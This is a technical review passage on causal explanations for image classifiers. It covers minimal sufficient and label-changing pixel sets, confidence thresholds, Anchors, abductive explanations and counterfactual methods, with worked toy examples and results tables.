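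In practice, tools usually test a weaker kind of sufficiency. Chockler and colleagues only require that the set keeps the label when one chosen replacement value fills the rest of the picture. The proof does not apply to this weaker kind, because a set that passes the test might lose the label when some other part of the picture becomes visible. Chockler and colleagues instead get a causal interpretation by starting from the fully masked picture. The label is absent there, and masking the pixels in the set is a cause of its absence, since restoring them would bring the label back. This works only if the fully masked picture has a different label from the original. If a plain black image already gets the label, the smallest sufficient set is empty.

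Chockler and Halpern also weaken the conditions by accepting features that satisfy them in most pictures rather than all. Theorem 1 has no obvious counterpart here, because the pictures that satisfy the sufficiency condition may not be the ones that satisfy the necessity condition. One of their examples, which they admit is contrived, uses pictures of eleven pixels, each black or white. The classifier gives a certain label if an even number of the last ten pixels are black, except that when none of them are black, it gives the label only if the first pixel is black. Suppose that 90% of pictures have an even number of black pixels among the last ten. A black first pixel then guarantees the label in 90% of pictures, which may sound like a good explanation, even though that pixel is part of a cause in only 1 out of 512 pictures that have the label and a black first pixel.

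Such percentages also depend on which pictures we count. In a typical population, almost every brain scan would get the label "no tumour", so for almost any pixel value, nearly all the scans with that value would get that label. Chockler and Halpern suggest counting only scans of patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour. We therefore still need information about patients, which the list of features leaves out, to decide which features explain the label.

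### The cost of checking a proposed cause

Checking whether something is a cause also takes less computation under causal independence. Computer scientists classify yes-or-no problems by how the work grows with the size of the input. A problem takes polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. It is in NP if suitable evidence lets us confirm a "yes" in polynomial time, and in co-NP if the same is true of a "no". The class $D^P$ contains problems that combine an NP question with a co-NP question and require a "yes" to both. A complete problem is among the hardest in its class, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any complete problem in these three classes.

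| Proposed cause | Causal models in general | Depth two, independent features |
|---|---|---|
| One variable | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| A set of variables | $D^P$-complete | co-NP-complete |

Halpern proved the results for causal models in general, and Chockler and colleagues proved those for depth two. In their version, a proposed cause is a set of pixels that would bring back the label if we restored them to a fully masked picture. The general problem is hard even for a single variable because we may have to search for the right facts to hold fixed. A picture requires no such search, so we can restore the one pixel and run the classifier.

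One run of the classifier shows whether a set of pixels is sufficient. It is harder to check that no smaller set within it is also sufficient. Finding one smaller set that keeps the label refutes the claim, but confirming it may require testing them all. We could test leaving out one pixel at a time if revealing more of a picture could never lose the label, but this isn't true of real classifiers. When Chockler and colleagues added pixels to a blank image in order of importance, ResNet50, a widely used network, was on average more confident during the process than it was about the complete photograph, by 5% to 22% depending on the dataset.

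These results assume that running the classifier takes a single quick step, and the exact problem is still infeasible. We cannot search all $2^{50176}$ subsets of a 224 by 224 picture, and checking one proposed set is not much easier. A set with 3% of the pixels, about the size ReX finds for ResNet50, has around 1,500 pixels, and the number of its subsets has more than 450 digits. ReX therefore uses an approximation whose number of classifier runs grows only in proportion to the number of pixels. It tests its final set on the classifier, so we know that the set keeps the label, but a smaller set inside it might also keep it.

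### Do pixels affect one another?

Chockler is an author of both papers behind these results, but the papers differ on whether causal independence is true of images. Chockler and colleagues (2026) call it accurate and "not just a convenient approximation". A classifier receives a grid of numbers rather than a scene. The numbers are correlated because real objects produced them, but overwriting some of them does not change the others. As evidence, they cite their "Photobombing" dataset, for which they placed patches over ordinary photographs. The results are valid images, and the uncovered pixels are unchanged. They make an exception for concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts and then derive the label from them.

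Chockler and Halpern (2024) think there may well be causal connections between pixels. They imagine two pixels, each with its own power supply, where the first turns the second off whenever it lights up. The classifier returns "active" if either is lit. With both supplies on, the first pixel is lit and the second is dark, just as Suzy's rock hits the bottle and Billy's does not. If the first had no power, the second would light up and the label would stay the same. An explanation tool that darkens the first pixel in the stored picture leaves the second dark too, so the label changes and the tool identifies the first pixel as the cause. Under Halpern's definition, the first pixel is also the cause. But the tool reaches this result by testing a picture that these pixels could never show with both supplies on. Chockler and Halpern conclude that good explanations will have to account for such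 connections, and in 2024 they knew of no approach that did.

Distinguishing the stored picture from whatever produced it resolves most of the disagreement. The pixels in a file are causally independent because we can overwrite any of them without affecting the others, but this independence may not hold for a screen or a scene. Chockler and colleagues go too far when they extend their argument to a real object placed in front of the subject, because a person who steps in front of a bus can cast a shadow on it, changing pixels that the person doesn't cover.

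Karimi (2026) argues in *Position* that research on explaining AI should aim for a causal model of the system behind the data. He thinks this causal model is the ground truth for what a correct explanation is, though he admits that it is hard to obtain. Many researchers instead blame their disagreements on the lack of any such ground truth. Karimi sorts explanations into six questions, two each about the data, the AI model's workings and its individual decisions, and proves that the true causal model is enough to answer all six.

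Karimi's proof shows less than it might seem to. He defines an accurate and complete answer as one that agrees with the true causal model, so we should expect the model to provide such answers. He also assumes no unmeasured common causes, which would be hard to establish for photographs from the internet. And his scheme uses a causal model of the world to answer questions about the environment, but a causal model of the network to answer questions about the network's internal workings.

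A model of the classifier seems to be enough to work out which pixels led to a label. We need a model of the world to work out what the label would have been if the scene had been different. For example, if the cat had left the lawn before the photograph was taken, its shadow would have gone too, but masking the cat leaves the shadow in the picture.

### What counts as one feature

The list of causes also depends on how we divide the image into features. This is a version of the problem of the pigeon that pecks at a scarlet target, where the same cause could be described in more or less detail.

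Pixels are the obvious choice because the classifier receives nothing else and we can change each one separately, but a single pixel means little to a person. Superpixels are still causally independent as long as they don't overlap, but as with LIME, the explanation then depends on where the boundaries run. If the decisive part of a picture is in the middle, dividing the picture into quadrants makes all four look equally important, and we learn nothing. ReX therefore repeats the analysis with different random divisions, 20 by default, and averages the results. For a photograph classified as "bus" in which a person stands in front of the bus, the map from one division was crude, but after ten it had two peaks, one on either side of the person.

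The method assumes that the most important pixels lie inside the most important superpixels. Chockler and colleagues accept that this assumption could fail for adversarial images, which are altered to fool the classifier, but they say they don't encounter the problem in practice.

Features can also be properties that spread over the whole picture. Some generative models build a picture from a short list of numbers, called latent factors. Changing one can alter many pixels together and still produce a plausible picture, which masking rarely does. But the factors come without names, and if one controls something people have no word for, an explanation that cites it is no more helpful than one that cites a single pixel.

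*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) uses named concepts such as "glasses" and "grey hair" instead. The framework consists of the classifier, a causal model that describes how the concepts affect each other, and a mapping that turns a set of concept values into a picture. The mapping also needs information about everything in the picture that the concepts don't cover, such as the background. Bjøru and colleagues put this information into additional variables that never appear in an explanation.

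To measure how important a concept is, they calculate a probability of sufficiency,

$$P(\hat{y}_{do(z = z')} = \hat{y}' \mid x, \hat{y}).$$

The probability of sufficiency is the probability that the classifier would have returned a different label $\hat{y}'$ if we had set the concept $z$ to another value $z'$, given the actual picture $x$ and its label $\hat{y}$. Suppose a classifier labels a man as young, and we set the concept "young" to false. The causal model might imply that he would then have grey hair with 70% probability. If the classifier labels him as old in the generated pictures with grey hair but not in the others, the probability of sufficiency is 70%.

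Bjøru and colleagues tried this on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled for features such as glasses and smiles. They trained a network to recognise young people and used the image generator StarGAN to alter the photographs. The network classified the people in their first two examples as young. Adding glasses changed neither label, but grey hair alone changed the man's label to old.

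These explanations are much easier to read than a set of pixels, but they lose most of the depth-two model's simplicity. Concepts can affect each other, and the output also depends on things that the concepts leave out, so Theorem 1 no longer applies. The calculation needs exact equations for the concepts, which no amount of data can fully reveal. Without them, it can at best give a range of probabilities. For CelebA, Bjøru and colleagues used a large language model to determine which concepts cause which. They also simplified the mapping by using the entire original photograph as the "remaining" information. Their framework requires this information to be independent of the concepts, but the photograph still shows the man's original hair.

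The vocabulary may also leave out something the classifier responds to. Bjøru and colleagues chose the concepts most strongly correlated with the attribute they wanted to predict. If the classifier had used something in the background, an explanation limited to these concepts could not include it. A list of all the pixels doesn't have this gap, which is a good reason to start with pixels when looking for faults in a classifier.

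### What to put in place of a masked feature

The value that replaces the masked pixels can also affect the explanation. Training photographs rarely contain large black or grey areas, so the network's label for a masked picture may depend on the mask as well as on the visible pixels.

Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, tried several replacement values for masked pixels in a photograph of an ibex. For each value, they looked for a small set of pixels that kept the label "ibex", and none of the resulting sets contained any part of the animal. They also object to using generated content as the replacement, because the explanation then depends on the generator, which is another black box.

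The Activation-Deactivation method leaves the image unchanged and switches off parts of the network. It currently works for convolutional networks, in which each number in a layer is computed from a small window of the layer before. At each layer, the method tracks how much of each window is visible. It sets a number to zero unless the visible share of its window is above a threshold, so that the masked region has no influence on later layers. When nothing is masked, the altered network gives exactly the same output as the original.

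Chanchal and colleagues tested the method on three convolutional networks and three datasets, with 150 random images from each dataset. To measure robustness, they pasted each set of pixels onto 100 backgrounds and counted how often the network still returned the label. They report that their method did 30% to 40% better than the alternatives on average robustness and up to 22% better on transferability, which is how often a different network returns the same label for those pixels. No single replacement value worked best in every case. For one network, the minimum and maximum pixel values did about equally well on two datasets, but zero was best on the third.

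A possible objection is that larger sets of pixels are naturally more robust, because they contain more of the original picture. Chanchal and colleagues use this argument themselves to dismiss the high transferability of one rival method, which produced much larger sets. But their own sets are also fairly large. These are the average sizes, as a percentage of the picture, when ReX searched for sets that keep at least 90% of the network's original confidence in photographs from ImageNet, a standard dataset:

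| Replacement | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-V2 | RegNetY-12GF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum pixel value | 20.3% | 18.3% | 10.2% |
| Maximum pixel value | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9.7% |
| Zero | 11.0% | 17.4% | 6.3% |
| Average pixel value | 13.0% | 17.4% | 6.7% |
| Activation-Deactivation | 23.8% | 26.7% | 15.9% |

For ResNet-50, just changing the replacement value from zero to the maximum doubles the size of the explanation. Zero is not the minimum, because networks usually receive rescaled pixel values that can be negative. Activation-Deactivation produces the largest explanations for all three networks. Its advantage in robustness was especially clear for EfficientNet-V2 and RegNetY-12GF, where its explanations are also about 45% to 55% larger than the largest from masking, so size may account for part of the advantage.

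It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Activation-Deactivation also selects different pixels. Chanchal and colleagues measured overlap on a scale from 0 (no shared pixels) to 1 (identical sets). Sets from different replacement values overlapped with each other by 0.56 to 0.78, but with the sets from Activation-Deactivation by at most 0.2 to 0.47, depending on the network and dataset.

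Another limitation is that some windows lie across the edge of the masked region, so information about the hidden pixels can leak through. The method also requires access to the network's internals, which the owners of a commercial system may not give. The test with 100 backgrounds was much harder to pass when the backgrounds were photographs of other things rather than plain colours. Even at the strictest confidence level, the sets from Activation-Deactivation kept their label on only about 20% of the photographs. A set of pixels can therefore be sufficient when the rest of the picture is blank or switched off, but usually fail to produce the label against a real scene.

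## The smallest part of the image that keeps the label

One way to decide which features to name is to find out how little of the picture the classifier needs. Chockler and colleagues turn this idea into a definition with two conditions, which they call EXIM1 and EXIM2. A set of pixels explains the label if it satisfies both:

- EXIM1: if we start from the fully masked picture and restore the pixels in the set, the classifier returns the original label.
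- EXIM2: no smaller set within it satisfies EXIM1.

In symbols, EXIM1 is

$$(M, \vec{u}_0) \models [\vec{V}_{exp} = 1](O = 1).$$

Here $M$ is the causal model of the classifier, $\vec{u}_0$ is the situation in which every pixel is masked, and $\vec{V}_{exp}$ contains the variables of the pixels in the set. The square brackets mean that we intervene to make these pixels visible, and $O = 1$ means that the classifier then returns the original label. A set that satisfies both conditions is a minimal sufficient set.

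We can find every such set for the cat on the lawn by going through the 16 maskings from the fewest visible patches to the most. With nothing visible, the label is "not cat" (row 16), so the empty set fails EXIM1. Of the four single patches, only the tail (C) produces "cat" (row 14), so it is a minimal sufficient set, and any larger set that contains it violates EXIM2. Three pairs don't include the tail. The ears with the grass fail (row 9), as do the eyes with the grass (row 7), but the ears with the eyes succeed (row 11). Neither the ears (A) nor the eyes (B) are enough alone, so A and B together are the second minimal sufficient set. The only remaining set is A, B and D, which violates EXIM2 because it contains A and B. The grass (D) is in neither minimal set.

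A set of patches is "minimal" here if nothing can be dropped from it, even if a smaller set exists. The ears and eyes are a minimal set, even though the tail also keeps the label with one patch instead of two. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) calls a set like this "subset-minimal" and the smallest set "cardinally-minimal", while *FAME* (2026) reserves the word "minimum" for the smallest set. If we required the smallest set, we would always name the tail and never the ears and eyes. That preference would partly depend on how we divided the picture. If we cut the tail patch in half and the classifier needed both halves, both sets would have two patches.

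### What the rest of the picture may contain

Whether a set of pixels is sufficient depends on what else is in the picture. EXIM1 tests a set against one blank background, and a set that passes can lose its label when more of the same picture is visible. Kelly and Chockler (2025) give an example in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*. ResNet50 labelled a photograph "ladybug", and it gave the same label to a small set of the photograph's pixels on a blank background. When Kelly and Chockler restored a few more pixels (the paper gives the number as both 10 and 20), the label changed to "adolescent newt".

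A broader test uses a chosen set of pictures, which Chockler and Halpern call $\mathcal{K}$, such as the original photograph and all its partial maskings. The features are sufficient if every picture in $\mathcal{K}$ gets the label once we give those features their original values. In the cat example, the tail passes because all eight rows in which it is visible have the label "cat". The ears and eyes pass too. The ladybug's pixels fail because one partial masking that leaves them visible is labeled "newt".

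Few sets of features meet the requirements for every picture, so Chockler and Halpern also define a partial explanation and measure its quality with a pair of numbers $(\alpha, \beta)$.

- $\beta$ concerns sufficiency. It is the probability that a picture from $\mathcal{K}$ gets the label once we give the features their original values.
- $\alpha$ concerns necessity. We look only at pictures in $\mathcal{K}$ that already have both these feature values and the label, and $\alpha$ is the probability that at least one of the features is part of a cause of the label.

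Suppose that $\mathcal{K}$ consists of the 16 maskings of the cat picture and that all of them are equally likely. The best pairs we can then claim are as follows:

| Visible features | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Tail | 1 | 1 |
| Ears and eyes | 1 | 1 |
| Ears | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Grass | 0 | 5/8 |

Making the ears visible produces "cat" if the eyes or the tail are also visible. This is true three quarters of the time, so $\beta = 3/4$. The ears are visible and the label is "cat" in six rows. The ears are part of a cause in the four rows where the eyes are also visible. In the other two (rows 3 and 10), the label depends on the tail alone, so $\alpha = 4/6$.

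The grass shows why we need both numbers. Its $\beta$ of 5/8 seems fairly high, but 10 of the 16 maskings have the label "cat" anyway, and the grass never contributes. The eleven-pixel classifier was a more extreme case, with a $\beta$ of 0.9 and an $\alpha$ of 1/512 for the black first pixel.

The choice of $\mathcal{K}$ matters most when the label means that something is absent. If a brain-scan classifier labels a blank scan "no tumour", EXIM1 makes the empty set the only explanation. Chockler and Halpern suggest restricting $\mathcal{K}$ to pictures in which only the most suspicious regions vary and everything else is white. The explanation would then be about those regions, as a radiologist might point to a shadow and say why it is harmless. They also suggest that, if we know how small a tumour can be, we could name a "net" of pixels that cannot belong to a tumour, spaced closely enough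 that no tumour would fit between them. They did not test either proposal, and in 2024 they knew of no tool that could explain an absence. Existing tools rank pixels by importance, but a tumour could be anywhere in the brain, so no pixel matters much more than the others.

### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, had already proposed a probabilistic kind of sufficiency. An anchor is a set of conditions that almost guarantees a prediction. In their example about film reviews, a review that contains the words "not" and "bad" almost always gets the prediction "positive". Formally, $A$ is an anchor for the input $x$ if $x$ satisfies it and

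$$\mathbb{E}_{D(z \mid A)}\left[\mathbf{1}_{f(x) = f(z)}\right] \geq \tau,$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $z$ is a random variant of $x$ that also satisfies $A$. The left-hand side is the share of such variants that get the same prediction as $x$, and Ribeiro and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ to 0.95.

For images, $A$ is a set of superpixels. Each variant keeps these superpixels and shows another picture everywhere else. The threshold $\tau$ therefore serves much the same purpose as $\beta$, and the variants correspond to $\mathcal{K}$. Nothing in the definition corresponds to $\alpha$. But if several anchors qualify, the method chooses the one that applies to the most variants, which makes it less likely to include superfluous superpixels such as the grass. The method estimates the share of matching predictions from samples because computing it exactly is infeasible.

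In one example, the network Inception-V3 labelled a photograph "beagle", and the anchor consisted of various parts of the dog. Ribeiro and colleagues then looked at variants that the network still labelled "beagle" with more than 90% confidence, including some that showed the dog underwater, in the sky or with a human body. The network evidently did not depend on these details, although people would think they rule out a beagle.

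The main argument for testing many backgrounds is that it lets people know when an explanation applies. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict what a classifier would do with new cases, and to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. After seeing one anchor, the students were right in 93% to 100% of the predictions they made, depending on the task, compared with 58% to 98% after one explanation from LIME. They made predictions for only 25% to 43% of cases with anchors, compared with 54% to 89% with LIME, so they seem to have known better when to abstain. However, none of the tasks used anchors made of superpixels. Two tasks used tables of data about people, and the other two used questions about a photograph, with words from the question as the anchor.

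Ribeiro and colleagues admit that their image variants are quite unrealistic and that the resulting explanations cannot be compared across images. A threshold of 95% is also very hard to meet if the other pictures are ordinary photographs, because the sets that Chanchal and colleagues tested usually lost their label on such photographs.

### Every possible filling

The strictest test requires the features to produce the label whatever the rest of the picture contains. Researchers who base explanations on formal logic call a set of features an "abductive explanation" if it passes this test but would fail if any feature were removed. Kelly and Chockler prove that the causal definition gives exactly these sets when $\mathcal{K}$ contains every possible picture.

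Suppose that the toy classifier also returns "dog" whenever patch D, which now shows grass, shows a dog's face. The tail is then no longer enough, because someone could replace the grass with a dog's face. The minimal sufficient sets become the tail with the grass, and the ears and eyes with the grass. Nothing about the grass suggests a cat, and it is in both sets only because a dog's face in its place would change the label.

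A blank background is one of the possible fillings, so a set that works for every filling also works on the blank background. The smallest set can therefore only stay the same size or grow as we allow more fillings. Almost any region could contain something that changes a real network's label, so we should expect abductive explanations to be large. *EXP-CAM* (2025) reports that, on handwritten digits, abductive explanations typically included large connected regions of the digit, whereas its own method kept only 1% to 2% of the pixels and preserved both the label and the confidence. *EXP-CAM* concludes that the smaller sets are more faithful, but this doesn't follow, because they had to pass an easier test.

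Requiring a set of features to keep the label for every filling of the rest of the image makes it easier to check that nothing can be dropped. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) counts a set as minimal if removing any single feature makes it insufficient. This check is enough when the set must work for every filling, because adding a feature to a sufficient set only reduces the possible fillings, so the set stays sufficient. On a blank background, the same check can miss a smaller set that keeps the label. For example, a classifier might return "cat" for the ears alone and for the ears, eyes and tail together, but not for any two of them. Removing any one of the three patches then loses the label, even though the ears alone would have been enough.

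Nobody can test every filling by running the classifier. Kelly and Chockler argue that logic-based methods don't suit images because computing these explanations efficiently requires properties that image classifiers lack, such as always keeping a label when more of the picture is revealed. Other researchers use verifiers, programs that try to prove that a network's output stays the same under a given range of changes. *FAME*, *Explaining, Fast and Slow* and *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* all limit that range by keeping the other features within a set distance of their original values.

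This limit changes what the explanation means. If the distance is small, the proof covers faint changes to the other pixels but not the removal of an ear. If no faint change to the whole image alters the network's label, the explanation is the empty set, even if the label depends heavily on the cat. The proof also may not cover replacing the background with a blank one, since turning a white region black may be far outside the limit.

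Chockler and colleagues think that explanations for images are significantly less intuitive when the chosen pixels must be enough to keep the label whatever the other pixels are. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) accepts that such sets of pixels are correct but calls their interpretability "questionable", and proposes explanations made of features that the network computes internally. The grass in the dog example shows how an unintuitive result can arise.

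But Chockler and colleagues give little evidence for this point. They mention it in an appendix and cite only the results of applying Anchors to images, although the published anchor for the beagle consists of parts of a beagle. They also write that a good explanation should reveal what information a classifier uses, even if people don't find it intuitive. By that standard, an unintuitive result is not in itself an objection. A better objection is that an abductive explanation includes features that serve only to rule out content that may never occur. A single blank background has the opposite fault, because the classifier will rarely receive one outside the test. Choosing a realistic $\mathcal{K}$ avoids both faults, but someone then has to decide which pictures are realistic and how likely each is.

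### Comparing fifteen networks by the pixels they need

Most measurements of minimal sufficient sets use the blank background because it is the easiest to test. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, used such sets to compare 15 networks, three from each of five families. Inception, ResNet and ConvNext are convolutional families, while ViT and EVA are vision transformers, which divide the image into fixed patches and process them with a kind of network first developed for language.

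Kelly and colleagues selected 1,000 photographs from ImageNet at random, half of which had known correct labels. For each network and photograph, ReX ranked the pixels by importance and restored them in that order, with all other pixels set to zero, until the network gave the original label again. They used the same settings and random seed throughout, and kept only the first set of pixels that ReX found.

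These are the average sizes as a percentage of the picture. The ranges cover the three networks in each family, and the last three columns use only the photographs with known labels:

| Family | All | Correctly classified | Misclassified | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNext | 5.0–8.1 | 4.8–7.5 | 6.1–12.2 | 88–89% |
| EVA | 5.4–7.0 | 5.2–6.8 | 6.5–9.0 | 89% |
| ViT | 9.9–15.6 | 9.8–15.4 | 11.1–17.0 | 87–90% |
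| ResNet | 13.4–14.4 | 13.0–13.7 | 15.5–18.7 | 83–84% |
| Inception | 23.0–25.0 | 22.4–24.6 | 26.1–27.1 | 80–84% |

The Inception networks needed about 3.6 times as much of the picture as the ConvNext networks. The differences between families were statistically significant, as were the differences within every family except Inception.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that larger networks tend to need smaller sets of pixels to keep the label. EVA Giant, which has about a billion parameters, needed 5.4% of the picture on average. But both ViT Huge networks needed more pixels than ViT Large. The networks also differ in design, input size and training data, so the comparison cannot show that size itself makes the difference.

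We also can't tell from size alone whether a small set is a good sign. Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may indicate overfitting, meaning that a network has learned details of its training pictures that don't carry over to new ones. They worry about relying on such networks in healthcare or navigation. But they also observe that almost every picture ReX tests is unlike anything in the training data, and that a network has to handle such pictures well to have a small set. That would make a small set a good sign, and would mean that the Inception networks have large sets because they handle blank regions poorly.

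The sets also overlapped very little. Kelly and colleagues measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. It ranges from 0 for no shared pixels to 1 for identical sets. They compared the most accurate network of each family on photographs that these networks classified correctly. The average coefficient for a pair of networks ranged from 0.14 (EVA and Inception) to 0.30 (ConvNext and ViT). For one photograph of a seashell, most networks' sets were near the top of the shell, but a ResNet's was elsewhere. For a pinwheel, only two of the networks' sets shared any pixels.

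Part of this disagreement comes from the method. If a set that covers 5.4% of the picture lies entirely inside one that covers 23%, their Dice coefficient is only 0.38, so the coefficient for EVA and Inception could not have been much higher. Many pictures also have several sufficient sets, but the study used only one per network. The top of the shell and its base might each be sufficient for both networks, with ReX finding the top first for one network and the base first for the other. The low overlap therefore shows that the top-ranked pixels differ, but not that the networks rely on different things.

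The average set was larger for misclassified photographs in all 15 networks. After adjusting for the networks' different accuracies, Kelly and colleagues estimated the increase at 2.6% of the picture's area, with a standard error of 0.4%. In a smaller check with 50 photographs from another dataset, Caltech-256, the estimate was 3.3%. They suggest that an unusually large set could be a warning that a label may be wrong.

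The effect is probably too small to help much with a single photograph. For a different vision transformer, Chockler and colleagues found that ReX's sets covered 16.9% of an ImageNet photograph on average, with a standard deviation of 13.3%. An increase of 2.6% would be hard to notice amid that much variation. Some of ImageNet's labels are also wrong, so some of the "misclassified" photographs may have been classified correctly.

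The individual mistakes are more informative. All of the best networks labelled a photograph of a grey fox "hyena". Their minimal sets were around the middle and rear of the body and left out the tail, whose black stripe and tip help people recognise the animal. This suggests that the networks may have ignored the tail, but it doesn't prove it, because a minimal set leaves out any pixels that aren't needed to keep the label. In another photograph, a ConvNext and an EVA network had sets of similar size and position, but one returned "television" and the other "home theater". The sets don't explain why these two networks disagreed.

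### Sets that barely keep the label

A possible objection to minimal sufficient sets is that the classifier may have almost no confidence in the label when it sees only the set. With 1,000 classes, a label could in principle win with a probability barely above 0.1%. In a real example from Kelly and Chockler, ResNet50 labelled a photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6, but its confidence was only 0.04 when it saw just the sufficient set. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that some of their sets have very low confidence, and they leave open whether we should disregard results below some confidence level.

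An earlier form of the idea included a minimum score. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, proposed "sufficient input subsets", which are minimal sets of features whose values alone are enough for the same decision, even if all the other values are missing. They found these sets by backward selection, which starts from the complete input and removes features step by step, and they applied the method to text, images and genetic data. *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022) sets out the exact criteria for a collection of such sets:

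- each set alone gives the class a score of at least $\tau$,
- no smaller set within it does, and
- the sets do not overlap, and masking all of them brings the score below $\tau$.

If the toy classifier scored "cat" as either 1 or 0, the collection would contain two sets, the tail alone and the ears and eyes together, because masking all three parts leaves only the grass.

If the scores are probabilities, a $\tau$ above 0.5 guarantees that the class is also the label, because the other classes' probabilities add up to less than 0.5. But then the method cannot explain pictures like the ladybug, for which ResNet50's confidence in the full photograph was only 0.46.

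Kelly and Chockler avoid this problem by making the threshold relative. They call a sufficient set $\delta$-confident if it keeps the label with a confidence of at least $\delta$ times the original. With $\delta = 0.5$, a set for the washbasin would need a confidence of at least 0.3, so the one with 0.04 would fail. The separate requirement to keep the label is still needed. Kelly and colleagues criticise another tool, SAG, for using only a relative threshold, because when the original confidence is low, SAG can accept combinations of patches for which the class is nowhere near the top.

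Adding a confidence threshold makes the sets larger. ReX's sets for ResNet50 covered about 3% of the image when they only had to keep the label, but 11% when Chanchal and colleagues also required them to keep 90% of the original confidence.

Requiring exactly the original confidence is too strict, because it can add pixels that count against the label. Kelly and Chockler looked for sets of pixels that match the original confidence to four decimal places and whose removal also changes the label. These sets took up about 53% of the image on average, and 82% of the washbasin image. A smaller set of pixels from that image had already reached a confidence of about 0.76, and the explanation included the additional pixels because they lowered it to the original 0.6.

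A moderate threshold $\delta$ addresses the objection about confidence, although its value is arbitrary. The threshold does not ensure that a set is sufficient on other backgrounds.

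## What would have to change for the label to change

A minimal sufficient set is the least that the classifier needs to see to return its label. We can also ask how little of the picture would have to change before the classifier returned a different label. The answer is a label-changing set, whose masking or replacement changes the label and from which nothing can be dropped. Many researchers call it a contrastive or counterfactual explanation. Kelly and Chockler call it a necessary explanation and, for masking, define it by reversing EXIM1:

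$$(M, \vec{u}_1) \models [\vec{V}_{exp} = 0](O = 0).$$

Here $\vec{u}_1$ is the situation in which every pixel is visible, and $O = 0$ means the classifier no longer returns the original label. This condition masks the set in the complete picture, whereas EXIM1 restores it to a blank one.

For the cat on the lawn, we can go through the 16 maskings again, from the fewest masked patches to the most. Masking any one patch leaves the label "cat" (rows 2 to 5), and so does masking four of the six pairs. If we mask any two of the ears, eyes and grass, the tail is still visible (rows 6, 8 and 10). If we mask the tail and the grass, the ears and eyes are still visible (row 11). The label changes when we mask the ears and the tail (A and C, row 7) or the eyes and the tail (B and C, row 9). It also changes when only the ears, only the eyes, only the grass or nothing is visible (rows 12, 13, 15 and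 16), but each of those maskings includes at least one of these two pairs. The two pairs are therefore the only label-changing sets.

The sufficient sets were different: the tail alone, and the ears with the eyes. The tail is enough to produce the label, but masking it is not enough to remove the label, because the classifier can still use the ears and eyes. To remove the label we have to block both routes to it. (The word "necessary" applies to the set as a whole. Neither the ears nor the tail are necessary for "cat", but at least one of the two has to be visible.)

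### How the two kinds of set fit together

In general, as with the cat picture, masking a set of features changes the label exactly when the set shares at least one feature with every sufficient set. This is because a masked picture keeps the label exactly when at least one sufficient set remains fully visible.

Label-changing sets look odd as explanations when several sets of parts are each sufficient for the label. Chockler and Halpern imagine a photograph of a cat with three explanations: the ears and nose, the tail and hind paws, and the front paws and fur. If these are the only sufficient sets, a label-changing set consists of one part from each pair, which gives $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ sets. One of them is the nose, the hind paws and the fur. Masking those parts would remove the label, but nobody would list them as the reason for seeing a cat.

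Kelly and Chockler prove the first half of the rule for classifiers that never lose a label when more of the picture becomes visible, and for sufficient sets that keep the label on every background under consideration. It can fail for sets that are sufficient only on a blank background. The made-up classifier from earlier returns "cat" for the ears alone and for the ears, eyes and tail together, but not for any two of them. Masking just the eyes removes the label, even though the ears are still visible and would be enough on a blank background. In a real case, the ladybug photograph, revealing a few more pixels changed the label to "adolescent newt" while the sufficient set stayed visible.

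Kelly and Chockler also state that contrastive explanations are equivalent to sufficient sets on a blank background. Read literally, this conflicts with the cat picture, where the two lists have no set in common, but it makes sense if both searches start from the same picture. Restoring the tail to the blank picture changes "not cat" to "cat", so the tail is both a sufficient set and the smallest change that flips the output. If we start from the photograph instead, the smallest changes are the two pairs.

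The direct way to find a label-changing set is to remove parts of the picture until the label changes, as Vermeire and colleagues do with image segments in their "evidence counterfactual". For the cat, we would need at most ten runs of the classifier, four for the single patches and six for the pairs. A picture with 50 superpixels has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, and if it has many sufficient sets, the label-changing sets may contain more than three superpixels. A search that skips most combinations to save time can return a larger set than necessary.

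### Asking why it is this bird rather than that one

Removing parts until the label changes doesn't let us choose the new label. Someone who asks why the classifier returned one label usually has another in mind, called the foil, and naming it can shorten the list of answers. Suppose again that the toy classifier returns "dog" whenever patch D, which now shows grass, shows a dog's face, and that we may paste in new content as well as mask. Three sets of parts can now change the label: the ears and tail, the eyes and tail, and the grass alone. Only the grass explains why the label is "cat" rather than "dog", and only the other two sets explain why it is "cat" rather than "not cat".

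Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, built an early method for such questions. In one example, the photograph shows a crested auklet and the foil is another seabird, the red-faced cormorant. They point out that a saliency map for "crested auklet" might highlight the crown, the slender neck or the coloured beak, many of which the cormorant shares. Their method takes a second photograph, which the network labels "red-faced cormorant", and looks for regions to copy from it into the first. It selects the beak in both.

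The copying happens inside the network. Goyal and colleagues cut a convolutional network in two after its last convolutional layer. The first part, $f$, turns a picture into a grid of cells, each of which is a list of numbers that describes one region. The second part turns the grid into a log-probability for every class. If $I$ is the original photograph and $I'$ is the one with the foil's label, the edited grid is

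$$f(I^*) = (1 - a) \circ f(I) + a \circ P f(I').$$

The vector $a$ has a 1 for each cell to replace and a 0 for each cell to keep. The matrix $P$ rearranges the cells of the second photograph, so any of them can go in any position, and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. The aim is to change the label to the foil with as few replacements as possible.

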